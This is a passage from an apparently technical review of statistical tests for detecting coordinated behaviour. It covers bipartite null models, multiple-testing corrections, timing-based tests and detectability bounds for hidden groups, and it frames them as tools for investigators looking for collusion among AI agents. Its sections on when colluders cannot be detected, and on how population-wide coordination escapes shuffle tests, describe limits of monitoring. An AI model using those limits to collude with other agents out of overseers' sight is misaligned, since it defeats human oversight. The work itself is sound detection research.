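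*Pattern detection in bipartite networks* (2023) reports a proof that Curveball eventually samples all these tables equally often. It is still not known how many trades are enough for a given table. The review also explains that the program must count a step even when the two chosen agents have nothing to trade, for example because one opened only pages that the other also opened. Skipping such pairs is an easy mistake, and it makes some tables more likely than others.

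### How page popularity changes the expected overlap

A simple approximation shows how much popularity matters. If every pᵢₖ in the BiCM is small, then aᵢbₖ is small too, and the denominator 1 + aᵢbₖ is close to 1. The probability is then close to aᵢbₖ. Matching the totals gives

pᵢₖ ≈ dᵢmₖ / L,

where mₖ is the number of visitors to page k and L is the total number of entries in the table. Adding up p₁ₖp₂ₖ over all the pages gives an expected overlap of

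(d₁d₂ / L²) · Σ mₖ².

If m̄ is the average number of visitors per page and σ² is the variance, then L = N·m̄ and Σ mₖ² = N(m̄² + σ²). Substituting these gives

expected overlap ≈ (d₁d₂ / N) · (1 + ρ), where ρ = σ² / m̄².

The quantity ρ is the squared coefficient of variation of page popularity. If every page is equally popular, ρ is 0 and the formula reduces to the hypergeometric one. If a few pages get most of the visits, ρ can be large, and a test that ignores popularity will greatly underestimate the overlap due to chance.

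For example, suppose 100 agents use a site with 200 pages. Fifteen pages have 60 visitors each and the other 185 have 6 each, which makes 2,010 agent-page pairs and an average of 10.05 visitors per page. One agent opened 30 pages and the other 99 opened 20 each. An investigator notices that the 30-page agent shares 12 pages with one of the others.

The hypergeometric test gives an expected overlap of 20 × 30 / 200 = 3, so 12 looks extraordinary. To apply the sparse formula, the investigator first averages the squares of the visitor numbers:

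(15 × 3,600 + 185 × 36) / 200 = 303.3.

Dividing by 10.05² gives 3.00, so ρ is about 2 and the expected overlap is about 9.

That is somewhat too high because the approximation fails for the popular pages. It gives the 30-page agent a 30 × 60 / 2,010 = 90% chance of opening each one, and it would give an agent with 34 pages a "probability" above 1. In the full BiCM, the 30-page agent opens each popular page with probability 0.73 and each rare page with probability 0.103. For a 20-page agent, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.060. The expected overlap is then about 7.7 pages, with about 6.6 from the popular pages and about 1.1 from the rare ones.

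| Null model | Expected overlap | p-value for sharing 12 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hypergeometric | 3 | 0.0000008 |
| BiPCM | 3 | 0.00006 |
| BiCM | 7.7 | 0.04 |
| Curveball shuffle | about 7.5 | about 0.015 |

With 4,950 pairs to test, the investigator needs a much stricter cutoff than the usual 0.05. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 4,950, or about 0.00001. The link passes this cutoff only under the hypergeometric test. Under either model that accounts for page popularity, the overlap is mildly unusual, and dozens of the 4,950 pairs would be expected to show one like it by chance.

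The BiPCM also rejects the link. It has the same expected overlap as the hypergeometric test, and its p-value is about seventy times larger only because its distribution of overlaps is wider.

### Which pages the agents share

All four p-values depend only on the number of shared pages, so twelve popular pages give the same result as twelve rare ones, even though the rare ones would be far stronger evidence. In the BiCM for this example, the chance that these two agents share at least twelve rare pages is about 2.5 in a billion, which easily passes the Bonferroni correction. An investigator who only counts shared pages could therefore miss a pair that meets on rarely visited pages.

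Tumminello and colleagues dealt with this by sorting items by popularity and running a separate hypergeometric test within each group. Within a group, all items are equally popular, so the test's assumption holds. They tried it on a database of 66 organisms and 4,873 families of genes. Every pair of organisms shares some gene families, so the unfiltered graph has all 2,145 possible links, but only 216 remained after a Bonferroni correction. However, each group contains fewer items, so each test has less evidence. For a database of films and actors, the groups would have been too small to be useful, so they ignored differences in how many films each actor had made and warned that some of the resulting links would be false positives.

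An investigator can also give rare items more weight, as Pacheco and colleagues did with TF-IDF for retweets, but must then apply the same weights to the shuffled tables.

Agents may also be unable to open some pages. Suppose half the agents have access to a code repository and the other half to a customer database. Agents in the same half will share many more items than a shuffle that ignores permissions would produce. *Stochastic Degree Sequence Model with Edge Constraints (SDSM-EC) for Backbone Extraction* (Neal and Neal, 2023) adapts a BiCM-like model to this situation by setting the probability of every impossible combination to zero and estimating the rest by regression. In the paper's made-up example, Harvard students join only Harvard clubs and Yale students only Yale clubs. The ordinary model links students within each university, while the adapted model finds no links.

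The adapted model was also tested on 1,829 observations of play among 53 preschool children. Some of the children could never have played together, because they were in different classrooms or attended at different times of day. The ordinary model validated 153 links, and the adapted one validated 85. The links that disappeared were between children who could have met. The ordinary model had underestimated how often these children would meet by chance, because its randomised data also paired them with children they could never have met.

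The same method can set a probability to 1, such as for a page that the software opens whenever an agent starts. The investigator needs to know that the restriction was imposed from outside. If the agents could have opened both the repository and the database but split into two groups on their own, a test that treats the split as compulsory will not detect it.

### How much the choice changes the graph

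Neal, Domagalski and Sagan (2021), in *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model for Extracting the Backbone*, measured the effect of ignoring item popularity in simulated tables of 100 agents and 100 items. They used the Jaccard index (the number of links in both graphs divided by the number in either) to compare the links validated by the hypergeometric test with those validated by exact shuffling. The index averaged 0.863 when item popularity followed a bell curve and 0.186 when most items were obscure and a few were very popular. The popularity of web pages and tools usually looks more like the second case.

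*How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (Catalano and Mantegna, 2026) compares all four models on three real datasets. The first is the gene database that Tumminello and colleagues used, in which popularity varies a lot (ρ = 0.87). The second records which of 1,348 products each of 226 countries specialises in exporting (ρ = 0.26). The third lists which of 508 ingredients appear in 4,454 recipes, nearly all of which have a similar number of ingredients (ρ = 0.02). The paper applies a Bonferroni correction throughout and uses exact shuffling as the benchmark.

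In the table below, precision is the share of a model's links that the benchmark also validates, and recall is the share of the benchmark's links that the model finds.

| Null model | Genomes: links (precision, recall) | Trade: links (precision, recall) | Recipes: links (precision, recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball (benchmark) | 882 | 672 | 373 |
| BiCM | 604 (1.00, 0.69) | 291 (1.00, 0.43) | 228 (1.00, 0.61) |
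| BiPCM | 2,021 (0.44, 1.00) | 907 (0.74, 1.00) | 236 (1.00, 0.63) |
| Hypergeometric | 2,067 (0.43, 1.00) | 1,532 (0.44, 1.00) | 293 (1.00, 0.79) |

The hypergeometric test validates 96% of all pairs of organisms, so it is nearly useless as a filter there. The BiCM validates only links that the shuffle also accepts, but it misses at least a third of those links, and in some cases half or more.

Catalano and Mantegna explain most of this by the mean and variance of the overlap under each model. If a model's mean is too low, the observed overlap looks more exceptional than it should, and the test validates too many links. If its variance is too high, large overlaps look ordinary, and the test validates too few. In the genome and trade data, the hypergeometric test's mean is too low and its variance is about right. The BiCM has a good mean but too much variance, because its totals fluctuate.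 The BiPCM has both faults, but they partly cancel, so it adds only 235 links to the benchmark's trade graph, while the hypergeometric test adds 860.

The formulas show the difference between the last two models. Both have the mean μ = d₁d₂/N, but the variances are

- hypergeometric: μ · (N − d₁)(N − d₂) / (N(N − 1))
- BiPCM: μ · (1 − d₁d₂/N²).

For the agents with 20 and 30 pages, these are 2.3 and 3.0. Even this small difference has a large effect on p-values this tiny, because they depend on the far tail of the distribution, which is very sensitive to width.

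In the recipe data, popularity hardly varies, so ignoring it does little harm. All three approximations slightly overestimate the mean, which makes them miss links. The hypergeometric test does best because its variance is closest to the shuffle's. Catalano and Mantegna found that the two variances were close in all three datasets, but say they can't fully explain why.

They also tried a hybrid with the BiCM's mean and the hypergeometric variance. Its recall was 0.86 for genomes, 0.97 for trade and 0.78 for recipes, with precision of 1.00, 0.87 and 1.00. This is promising, but they tested it on the same three datasets that had led them to the idea.

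#### The benchmark is another null model

A "false positive" in this comparison is a link that one null model validates and another rejects. Nobody knows which pairs of countries or ingredients are really linked, and Catalano and Mantegna say explicitly that exact shuffling is not the ground truth. They chose it because it keeps the most information about the real table. The BiCM's perfect precision therefore means only that it is stricter than the shuffle. The genome data also show that validating a link reveals little about its cause. Exact shuffling validates 41% of the pairs of organisms, and the clusters that Tumminello and colleagues found in the same data follow lines of descent. AI agents copied from one model could likewise be similar because they share an origin.

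Neal and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data in which the groups were known. They generated tables of 200 agents and 1,000 items, divided both into two groups, and varied the share of entries that joined an agent to an item in its own group. They then used modularity to measure how well the validated links matched the groups. Modularity is near 0 if the links are unrelated to the groups, and in this test it could approach 0.5. When 80% of the entries were within groups, the BiCM and exact shuffling, which both account for popularity, reached about 0.49, and the hypergeometric test reached 0.39. At 65%, the BiCM and exact shuffling still reached about 0.37. This supports using these two methods, although the simulated groups were more like groups with shared interests than groups that had made a plan.

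Exact shuffling also has a serious limitation, because it can detect a group that behaves differently from the rest of the population but not a plan that the whole population follows. Shuffling keeps the number of visitors to each page, and that number determines how many links the page creates. The total overlap across all pairs is therefore the same in every shuffled table as in the real one, and some pairs can exceed their expected overlap only if others fall short. If all 100 agents agreed to meet on the same ten pages, every shuffle would put all 100 of them on those pages again, and no link would stand out. For the same reason, a hub item such as a wiki's front page is useless as evidence in these tests, even if the agents do use it to meet.

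#### Can the models be reconciled?

Cimini and colleagues ran the four models on a table of scientific fields and the countries that are strong in them. At the same cutoff, the number of validated links sometimes differed between models by a factor of ten. When they adjusted each model's cutoff so that all four kept the same number of links, the graphs became much more alike. They recommend choosing the cutoffs that make the groups in the graph most similar across models.

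Neal and colleagues found something similar for the BiCM and exact shuffling. In data on 100 firms with offices in 196 cities, Milan and Paris share 26 firms. The p-value for this overlap is 0.0033 under exact shuffling and 0.0275 under the BiCM, so a cutoff of 0.025 keeps the link under exact shuffling but drops it under the BiCM. In their simulations, a BiCM graph with a significance level of about 0.13 was usually very similar to an exact-shuffling graph with a level of 0.05.

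Matching the graphs in this way helps someone who wants a readable map of science, but it is less useful to an investigator of collusion, who needs to know whether *any* link is stronger than expected by chance. A rule that fixes the number of links in advance can't show that, and neither can Pacheco and colleagues' 0.5% rule.

### Correcting for thousands of tests

*A primer on statistically validated networks* (2019) explains that validating a whole graph requires correcting for the number of tests. The two usual corrections control different error rates.

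The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of accepting even one false link. With t tests and a tolerated risk α, it accepts a link only if its p-value is below α/t. The limit holds even when the tests are not independent, which matters because pairs such as A–B and A–C both involve A. *Core of communities in bipartite networks* (2017) notes that the correction also misses many real links.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of validated links that are false. To keep it at or below α, the investigator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/t, and validates the first k links. The cutoff becomes more lenient as more links pass. For instance, if 100 of the 4,950 pairs pass at α = 0.05, the cutoff is 100 × 0.05 / 4,950, or about 0.001, which is a hundred times the Bonferroni cutoff. About five of the 100 links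 should be false.

The FDR procedure can keep many more links than the Bonferroni correction. Tumminello and colleagues' graph of films that share actors had 2.9 million links before testing. The FDR procedure kept 205,553 of them, and the Bonferroni correction kept 29,281. The FDR seems the better choice for an investigator choosing which pairs' messages to read, since a few wasted hours do little harm. Accusing a particular pair requires evidence closer to the Bonferroni standard.

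In either case, t has to include every test the investigator ran. Testing pages, tools and tasks separately triples the number of tests, and so does trying three null models and reporting the one with the most links. Neither correction can fix a bad null model. In the example, the hypergeometric p-value of 0.0000008 easily passed the Bonferroni correction.

#### Why the number of shuffles limits the p-value

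Exact shuffling also has a problem when there are many tests. If r of S shuffles match or beat the real overlap, the p-value is (r + 1)/(S + 1), which can't be smaller than 1/(S + 1), however unusual the pair is.

The p-value should be calculated as (r + 1)/(S + 1) rather than r/S, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the null model is true, the real log is one more random table. Ignoring ties, it is equally likely to have any rank among the S + 1 tables, so it ranks first with probability 1/(S + 1). Reporting p = 0 in that case would wrongly imply that the result was impossible under the null model. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the conditions under which the corrected formula is exact. If shuffles can repeat, the formula gives p-values that are slightly too large.

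The error is small for one test but serious across thousands. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and these will pass any correction for multiple testing because zero is below every cutoff. With 4,950 pairs of agents, the same mistake would produce about five links that look certain.

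With the correct formula, 1,000 shuffles create the opposite problem. The smallest possible p-value is then about 0.001, roughly 100 times the Bonferroni cutoff for 4,950 pairs, so no link can pass and the graph will be empty whatever the agents did. The FDR procedure could validate links only if at least 99 pairs reached that minimum p-value.

The investigator needs at least 98,999 shuffles to reach the Bonferroni cutoff, and with that minimum a pair passes only if no shuffle matches its overlap. A reliable decision takes more shuffles, and Neal and colleagues calculated how many for 100 agents and 1,000 items, using a two-sided test and a 5% risk of error in each direction. A pair whose overlap no shuffle matched would need about 734,000 shuffles, or around 14 hours on their computer. A pair with a p-value close to the cutoff would need over 30 million, or about 25 days.

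The BiCM has no such limit because it calculates the tail of the distribution directly. Neal and colleagues found that computing a million of the probabilities it needs took about 0.026 seconds, and they recommend the BiCM whenever exact shuffling is impractical. It tends to validate too few links, which is the safer error in an investigation that could lead to an accusation.

### A test on nine influence operations

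The log of A to F and the 200-page example both count each page once. Silva and colleagues, whose two-column shuffle the first example uses, also count how many times an account used each item. They tested their method on nine collections of tweets, containing about 19 million posts by 152,000 accounts. Twitter had attributed roughly 10,000 of these accounts to state-backed influence operations. The rest were controls that had posted about related topics at around the same time.

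Silva and colleagues looked at retweeted posts, hashtags and web links. For each kind of item, they dropped accounts with fewer than ten posts, then items used by fewer than ten accounts, and then accounts left with fewer than ten different items. They compared the remaining accounts by cosine similarity with TF-IDF weights, as Pacheco and colleagues had done for retweets.

Their shuffle works on a list with one row for each time an account used an item. Unlike Curveball, it can give an account the same item several times. A full shuffle for every comparison would have taken too long, so they approximated it. For each level of account activity, they drew items at random from the list, in proportion to each item's popularity. They made 100,000 draws for each pair of activity levels and used the corrected formula, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001.

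Two pairs of accounts from the Cuban operation show why activity matters. Both pairs had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, so any fixed threshold that flagged the less active pair would also have flagged the more active one. But the p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair. The higher value means that most random pairs with the same activity were more alike than the more active pair. Under the null model, two accounts that each used hashtags ten times typically have a similarity of about 0.2. With 500 uses each, the typical similarity is above 0.9, because both accounts have used most of the popular hashtags in roughly the same proportions.

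In a sample of about 800,000 account pairs that shared at least one hashtag, fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01. A calibrated test would flag about 1% of pairs even if every account acted alone, so this count is not evidence of coordination. Silva and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing, and a Bonferroni correction would have left no significant pairs. The 1,933 Cuban and control accounts that passed the filters form about 1.9 million pairs, so the cutoff would be roughly 0.00000003, far below the smallest p-value their draws could give.

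They used the p-values to rank accounts instead. First they combined each pair's three p-values, either by taking the smallest or by multiplying them. Then they tried four ways of scoring each account across all its partners: the smallest pair value, the product of all the pair values, the number of links below a cutoff, and how central the account was in the resulting graph.

Multiplying at both stages worked best on average, with a mean AUC of about 0.75 over the nine operations. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen account from the operation ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen control, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUC was 1.00 (to two decimals) for the Venezuelan operation, 0.97 for the Cuban one and 0.93 for the Ecuadorian one, but below 0.7 for four others.

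For one of those four, an Iranian operation labelled Iran 6, the AUC was 0.34, so the control accounts usually looked *more* coordinated than the operation's accounts. Six of the eight variants of the method had an AUC below 0.5 on this dataset, and the lowest was 0.22. Silva and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The controls, chosen for their interest in the same topics, may have shared more hashtags and links with each other than the operation's accounts did. An investigator without labels could not have told whether a new log was more like the Venezuelan case or like Iran 6.

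The product score also tends to make accounts with many partners look suspicious, because each additional p-value below 1 makes the product smaller. This bias could matter for AI agents. An account with 40 partners and an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 for each would score 0.5⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹². An account with three partners and a p-value of 0.001 for each would score 10⁻⁹ and rank as less suspicious. Silva and colleagues note that neither the pair values nor the account scores are calibrated p-values.

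Another difficulty is that the operation's own activity helps determine which items are popular. In the Venezuelan data, 475 of the 579 accounts that passed the filters belonged to the operation. This evidently did not spoil the ranking, but a group that makes up most of a population could in principle make its favourite items look ordinary.

The filters also removed about half of the operations' accounts before scoring, so the AUC describes only the more active half. Many AI agents stop after a single task and might never use ten different items. Twitter labeled accounts without identifying which ones worked together, so the AUC can't show whether any particular link was correct. The method ignores timing, so two accounts that used the same rare hashtag a year apart look just as similar as two that used it in the same minute.

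## Testing synchronised timing, and how large a group must be to be detected

A timing test takes the pages that two agents shared as given and checks whether they used them unusually close together.

Most researchers choose a time window and link accounts that act on the same item within it. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tested how much the window matters. They built graphs linking accounts that reposted the same posts in 14 influence operations, using windows from ten seconds to a day. With very short windows, the groups that consisted mostly of an operation's accounts contained few outsiders. Such groups appeared in more than 80% of these short windows in two operations, but hardly ever in the Armenian operation and one of the Venezuelan ones. Longer windows detected slower operations but also included ordinary users who reposted the same content. Overlapping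 the windows made little difference, although the method also merged neighbouring windows, which may have had much the same effect.

The right window therefore depends on the group's pace, which an investigator doesn't know in advance. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues point out in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* that searching for the best window requires labelled data, which nobody has for a new operation.

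### Scoring a pair by the gaps between its actions

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci and colleagues compare the timing of two accounts' actions without using a time window. For each action by one account on a shared item, they measure the time until the other account's next action on that item. They do this in both directions and take the mean, leaving out any action after which the other account never acted on the item.

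In the six-agent log, A and B opened Archive once each, so their only gap is 9 seconds. Suppose instead that A had opened it at 0 and 60 seconds and B at 9 and 65 seconds. The gaps from A to B would be 9 and 5 seconds, the gap from B to A would be 51 seconds, and the mean of the three would be about 22 seconds.

A null model then redraws the timestamps of the actions on that item 100 times. If r of these redraws have a mean gap no longer than the real one, the p-value is (r + 1)/101, which is never below about 0.01.

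A pair that shares several items has a p-value for each. Fisher's method combines them through the sum of their logarithms,

X = −2 · Σ ln pₒ,

where pₒ is the p-value for item o. If the m p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which gives a single p-value for the pair. Weak evidence can add up this way. Twenty shared items with a p-value of 0.2 each have a combined p-value of about 0.009.

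The result doesn't show whether it was unusual for the two agents to share those items. A pair can score highly by always meeting on the front page within seconds of each other. Sharing a dozen obscure pages won't produce a high score if the agents do so hours apart.

### Four ways to redraw the times

Iannucci and colleagues compare four null models. All four preserve which account acted on which item and how often, and redraw only the times. They differ in where the new times come from.

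- The *uniform-modality* model spreads actions evenly over the whole period in which anyone performed that kind of action. A modality is a kind of action, such as sharing a link or using a hashtag.
- The *uniform-account* model spreads each account's actions evenly between that account's own first and last actions.
- The *account-activity* model keeps the date of each action and redraws the hour from the account's usual hours on that day of the week.
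- The *item-virality* model draws from the times at which all accounts acted on the item.

For example, suppose a log covers 30 days. Two agents were active on the same ten consecutive days, always between nine and ten in the morning. On one of those mornings, a new page appeared and forty agents, including these two, opened it at evenly spaced times over ten minutes. The two opened it five minutes apart. The table gives the approximate probability that redrawn times would be at least that close.

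| Null model | What it counts as chance | Probability of a gap of five minutes or less |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Only the overall span of the log | 0.0002 |
| Uniform-account | Being active in the same period | 0.0008 |
| Account-activity | Keeping the same hours on the same dates | 0.16 |
| Item-virality | Joining a rush to the same item | 0.75 |

With only 100 redraws, the two uniform models would both give a p-value of about 0.01. An investigator using either model would find the pair mildly suspicious, while one using the item-virality model would not find the pair suspicious.

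None of the four models allows for both daily habits and rushes. Iannucci and colleagues suggest that a joint model could, but warn that it would need further assumptions and might also treat real coordination as chance. The item-virality model also fails on items that only two accounts used, as with A and B on Archive. It can only redraw their times from the two real ones, so the new gap is always zero or nine seconds, and the p-value is 1 however close together the visits were.

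### How strong a hidden group's signal must be

A colluding group may not include any pair that stands out. To look for the group as a whole, Iannucci and colleagues turn each pair's p-value into a score,

Y = −ln p − 1.

If two agents act independently and the null model is calibrated, this score has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores for all pairs of the n agents form an n × n table. A colluding group of k agents forms a k × k block of higher scores in this table, though its rows and columns need not be adjacent. The group's signal, μ, is the mean score of its pairs. The geometric mean of those pairs' p-values is e^−(1 + μ), which is about 0.37 when μ = 0, the expected value for independent agents.

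Statisticians call this the planted-submatrix problem and have worked out how strong the block must be to be detected. Iannucci and colleagues adapt these results to their scores. They assume that in a colluding group, for any value x, a share x^λ of the p-values falls below x, where λ = 1/(1 + μ).

#### When no test can work

Below a certain signal, no test works reliably, however much computing time it gets. The argument compares logs without a group to logs with a group of k agents chosen at random. It uses the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more probable the observed scores are if there is a group. If L usually stays close to 1 in logs without a group, the two kinds of log are hard to tell apart. The average of L² in those logs is

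E[L²] = E[(1 − μ²)^(−K(K − 1)/2)],

where K is the number of agents that two randomly chosen groups of size k have in common. For any test, the probability of a false alarm and the probability of missing the group add up to at least

1 − ½ · √(E[L²] − 1).

Iannucci and colleagues place their information-theoretic boundary where E[L²] equals e, or about 2.718, which makes this total at least 0.34. In large populations, the boundary is approximately

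μ_IT = min{ √(2 · ln(n/k) / (k − 1)), √2 · n/k² }.

They call detection "impossible" below this threshold, which is slightly too strong, because the proof does not rule out a test with 17% false alarms and 17% misses. A test that ignored the log would have false alarm and miss rates that add up to 100%.

#### When fast tests work

The simplest fast test adds up the scores of all pairs. Without a group, the total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(n(n − 1)/2). A group adds μ · k(k − 1)/2 on average. Iannucci and colleagues set the sum boundary where this addition equals one standard deviation:

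μ_sum = √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)).

The test would catch a group exactly at this boundary only about a quarter of the time if the investigator allows a 5% false-alarm rate.

The spectral test calculates the largest eigenvalue of the score table, which measures the strongest single pattern in it. Without a group, this is about 2√n. A group contributes a pattern of strength μ(k − 1), which raises the largest eigenvalue only if it exceeds √n. The boundary is therefore

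μ_spec = √n / (k − 1).

Iannucci and colleagues call detection easy if the signal reaches the lower of these two boundaries, and hard if the signal falls below that boundary but above the information-theoretic one.

#### Ten colluders among 600 agents

With n = 600 and k = 10, the formulas give an information-theoretic boundary of 0.95, a spectral boundary of 2.72 and a sum boundary of 9.42. Detection is impossible below a signal of about 0.95, and fast methods can detect the group above about 2.7. The lower signal corresponds to a geometric mean of about 0.14 for the group's pair p-values, and the higher one to about 0.024.

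Of the 179,700 pairs, about 4,300 would have a p-value of 0.024 or lower even if every agent worked alone. The spectral test can still detect a group of ten agents because the low p-values within the group all involve those same ten.

Larger groups need much less signal:

| Colluders among 600 agents | Impossible below | Easy above | Geometric-mean p-value at the easy boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
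| 10 | 0.95 | 2.72 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.34 |

With 50 colluders, the hard zone has almost disappeared. With 100, the group can be detected even if its pairs are only slightly more synchronised than independent ones, provided the null model is calibrated. If it isn't, a small bias across all pairs could easily produce the same total.

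These formulas are approximations for large populations, so they are less accurate for a group of ten. Solving the equation for E[L²] numerically lowers the information-theoretic boundary from 0.95 to about 0.81. In the datasets that Iannucci and colleagues examined, the exact boundary was between 0.54 and 1.10 times the approximate one, with the largest differences for groups of fewer than ten accounts.

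#### What lies in between

An exhaustive search would calculate the total score of every possible group of k agents and check whether the highest is too high to be luck. Iannucci and colleagues show that for large groups and populations this works above

μ_scan = 2 · √(ln(n/k) / (k − 1)).

Between μ_IT and μ_scan, nobody has proved whether any test works for this kind of score. Ten colluders among 600 would need a signal of 1.35 according to the formula, but for a group this small, the formula underestimates how high the best group can score by luck. The same bound with the exact distribution of the scores gives about 2.25, not far below the spectral boundary. The search would also have to check about 1.5 × 10²¹ groups, which would take around 49,000 years at a billion per second.

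We don't know whether a better fast method exists. The usual evidence against one comes from the planted clique problem, where the task is to detect whether someone has secretly picked k of the n nodes in a random graph and added every link between them. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that decades of work have produced no fast algorithm for cliques much smaller than √n. Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel proved in *Universality of Computational Lower Bounds for Submatrix Detection* (2019) that if no such algorithm exists, hidden blocks are also hard to detect quickly for a wide range of score distributions.

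For groups of at least √n agents (about 25 out of 600), this hardness result roughly matches the sum boundary. For smaller groups it covers only very weak signals, so Iannucci and colleagues' "hard" rating means only that the sum and spectral tests fail, and another fast test may still succeed. Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*, include a test that uses only the highest score in the table. For small groups, the signal this test needs hardly grows with the population, whereas the spectral boundary grows with √n.

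The single-score test amounts to the Bonferroni correction applied to pairs. With ten colluders among 600 agents and a signal of 2.72, at least one of the group's 45 pairs would pass the Bonferroni cutoff slightly more than half the time. Among 6,000 agents, the spectral boundary rises to 8.6, but the Bonferroni test would still succeed half the time at a signal of about 3.7. These results assume that the group's p-values vary widely, so that a few are extremely small. If all 45 were exactly 0.024, none would pass the cutoff. With 100 redraws per item, a pair must also share at least six items before its combined p-value can pass the cutoff for 600 agents.

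### The null models on 26 influence operations

Iannucci and colleagues tested their method on 26 influence operations from a collection that Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) describe in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*. The operations range from 5 to 3,658 accounts, and the platform had attributed them to 16 state actors. Seckin and colleagues also collected about 303,000 control accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same dates.

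Iannucci and colleagues looked at seven kinds of action: using a hashtag, sharing a link, mentioning an account, replying to a post or an account, and reposting a post or an account. For each operation they drew one graph per kind of action and one that pooled all seven. They call these graphs layers, and there were 199 in total. Pairs that shared no items scored 0. An operation's signal was the mean score of its pairs.

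| Null model | Control pairs' mean score (median over layers) | Operation pairs' mean score (mean over layers) | Layers rated easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 0.055 | 3.43 | 84% |
| Uniform-account | 0.021 | 2.57 | 81% |
| Account-activity | 0.005 | 0.73 | 54% |
| Item-virality | −0.002 | 0.37 | 36% |

A calibrated null model would give the control pairs a mean score of 0. The values in the table look close to 0, but most control pairs share no items, and their scores of 0 pull the mean down. Even with these zeros, the control pairs in one pooled layer had a mean score of 1.48 under the uniform-modality model.

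The problem is clearer among the pairs that do share items. Iannucci and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution to these pairs' p-values, and its first parameter had a median of about 0.37 under the uniform models and 0.74 under the account-activity model. Both parameters would be 1 if the p-values were uniformly distributed. If the second parameter is 1, about 18% of innocent pairs have a p-value below 0.01 when the first parameter is 0.37, and about 3% do when it is 0.74, compared with 1% in a calibrated test.

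The account-activity model is better calibrated because it allows for people being online at the same hours, but it doesn't allow for rushes. In all 71 layers based on shared links, replies to a post or reposts of a post, the control pairs had a slightly positive mean score.

#### A stricter null model also hides real coordination

Under the models further down the table, the control pairs look less suspicious, but so do the operations' pairs. Under the item-virality model, the p-values of the operations' own pairs were close to uniform, and half of the layers showed no signal. If a group causes the rush to an item, the group's own times make up much of the pool this model draws from, so the group's synchronisation looks like chance.

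Some of the loss occurs because the data include only a sample of ordinary accounts. This leaves many posts and links with exactly two recorded users, and the model then gives a p-value of 1 whenever each of them acted once. A log that recorded every user of every item would avoid much of this problem. The 36% figure therefore probably exaggerates how much coordination the item-virality model absorbs.

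The uniform models' good results are also partly an artefact. The operations' accounts have complete timelines, which can span years, but Seckin and colleagues collected at most 100 posts from each control account, usually over a short period. Suppose two accounts share a link an hour apart. Under the uniform-account model, a gap that short would appear in about one redraw in 20,000 if both accounts were active for five years, but in about 8% of redraws if both were active for a single day. The model can therefore separate the operations from the controls partly by timeline length. Iannucci and colleagues also suspect a sampling artefact, and add that the platform may have caught only operations that made little effort to hide their timing.

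The same could happen in a log that mixes long-running agents with agents that live for one task. Under the uniform-account model, pairs of long-running agents would look more suspicious, even if none of the agents had any contact.

Despite these problems, ordinary accounts are an essential check. Earlier studies had suggested that different states coordinated their influence operations with each other. Iannucci and colleagues cite research by Pantè and colleagues (2025), which found that the statistical evidence for this disappeared once they included control accounts.

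#### Combining several kinds of action

If a group coordinates equally strongly in M kinds of action, and the scores are independent, adding the scores divides every boundary by √M. For example, using four kinds of action would lower the spectral boundary for ten colluders among 600 from 2.72 to 1.36.

The gain was smaller in the real data. The formula assumes that every pair shares items in every kind of action, but the average pair did so in only 1.34 of the seven. Different parts of an operation also tended to use different kinds of action, so pooling averaged strong signals with weak ones. The pooled layer was rated easy in 18 to 23 of the 26 operations, depending on the null model, but all of those operations were already easy for at least one kind of action alone. Pooling made the rating less sensitive to the null model. All four null models gave the same rating for 65% of the pooled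 layers, compared with 22% of the single-action layers.

### A significantly dense group is often the wrong group

The boundaries concern whether a group is present. An investigator also needs to identify its members, which is at least as difficult. Iannucci and colleagues searched every layer for a group whose members had high scores with each other. One of their methods starts with all the accounts and repeatedly removes the one whose removal most increases the mean score of the rest. Among the resulting sets with at least five accounts, it returns the one with the highest total score per account, which they call density.

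They then tested whether the group they found was unusually dense by shuffling the scores among the links 100 times and searching each shuffled graph with the same method. They tested whether it was the right group by checking if it contained more of the operation's accounts than a random set of the same size would (at the 5% level). They also report F1, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0, if the group contains none of the operation's accounts, to 1, if it matches the operation exactly.

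| Null model | Rating | Layers | Significantly dense group | Beat a random set | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Impossible | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.00 |
| | Hard | 25 | 22 | 4 | 0.00 |
| | Easy | 168 | 153 | 123 | 0.34 |
| Uniform-account | Impossible | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.00 |
| | Hard | 26 | 24 | 10 | 0.01 |
| | Easy | 162 | 157 | 132 | 0.35 |
| | No signal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Account-activity | Impossible | 51 | 47 | 15 | 0.00 |
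| | Hard | 24 | 21 | 8 | 0.01 |
| | Easy | 107 | 105 | 82 | 0.26 |
| | No signal | 17 | 17 | 7 | 0.08 |
| Item-virality | Impossible | 14 | 14 | 3 | 0.00 |
| | Hard | 13 | 13 | 6 | 0.01 |
| | Easy | 72 | 72 | 42 | 0.17 |
| | No signal | 100 | 85 | 33 | 0.03 |

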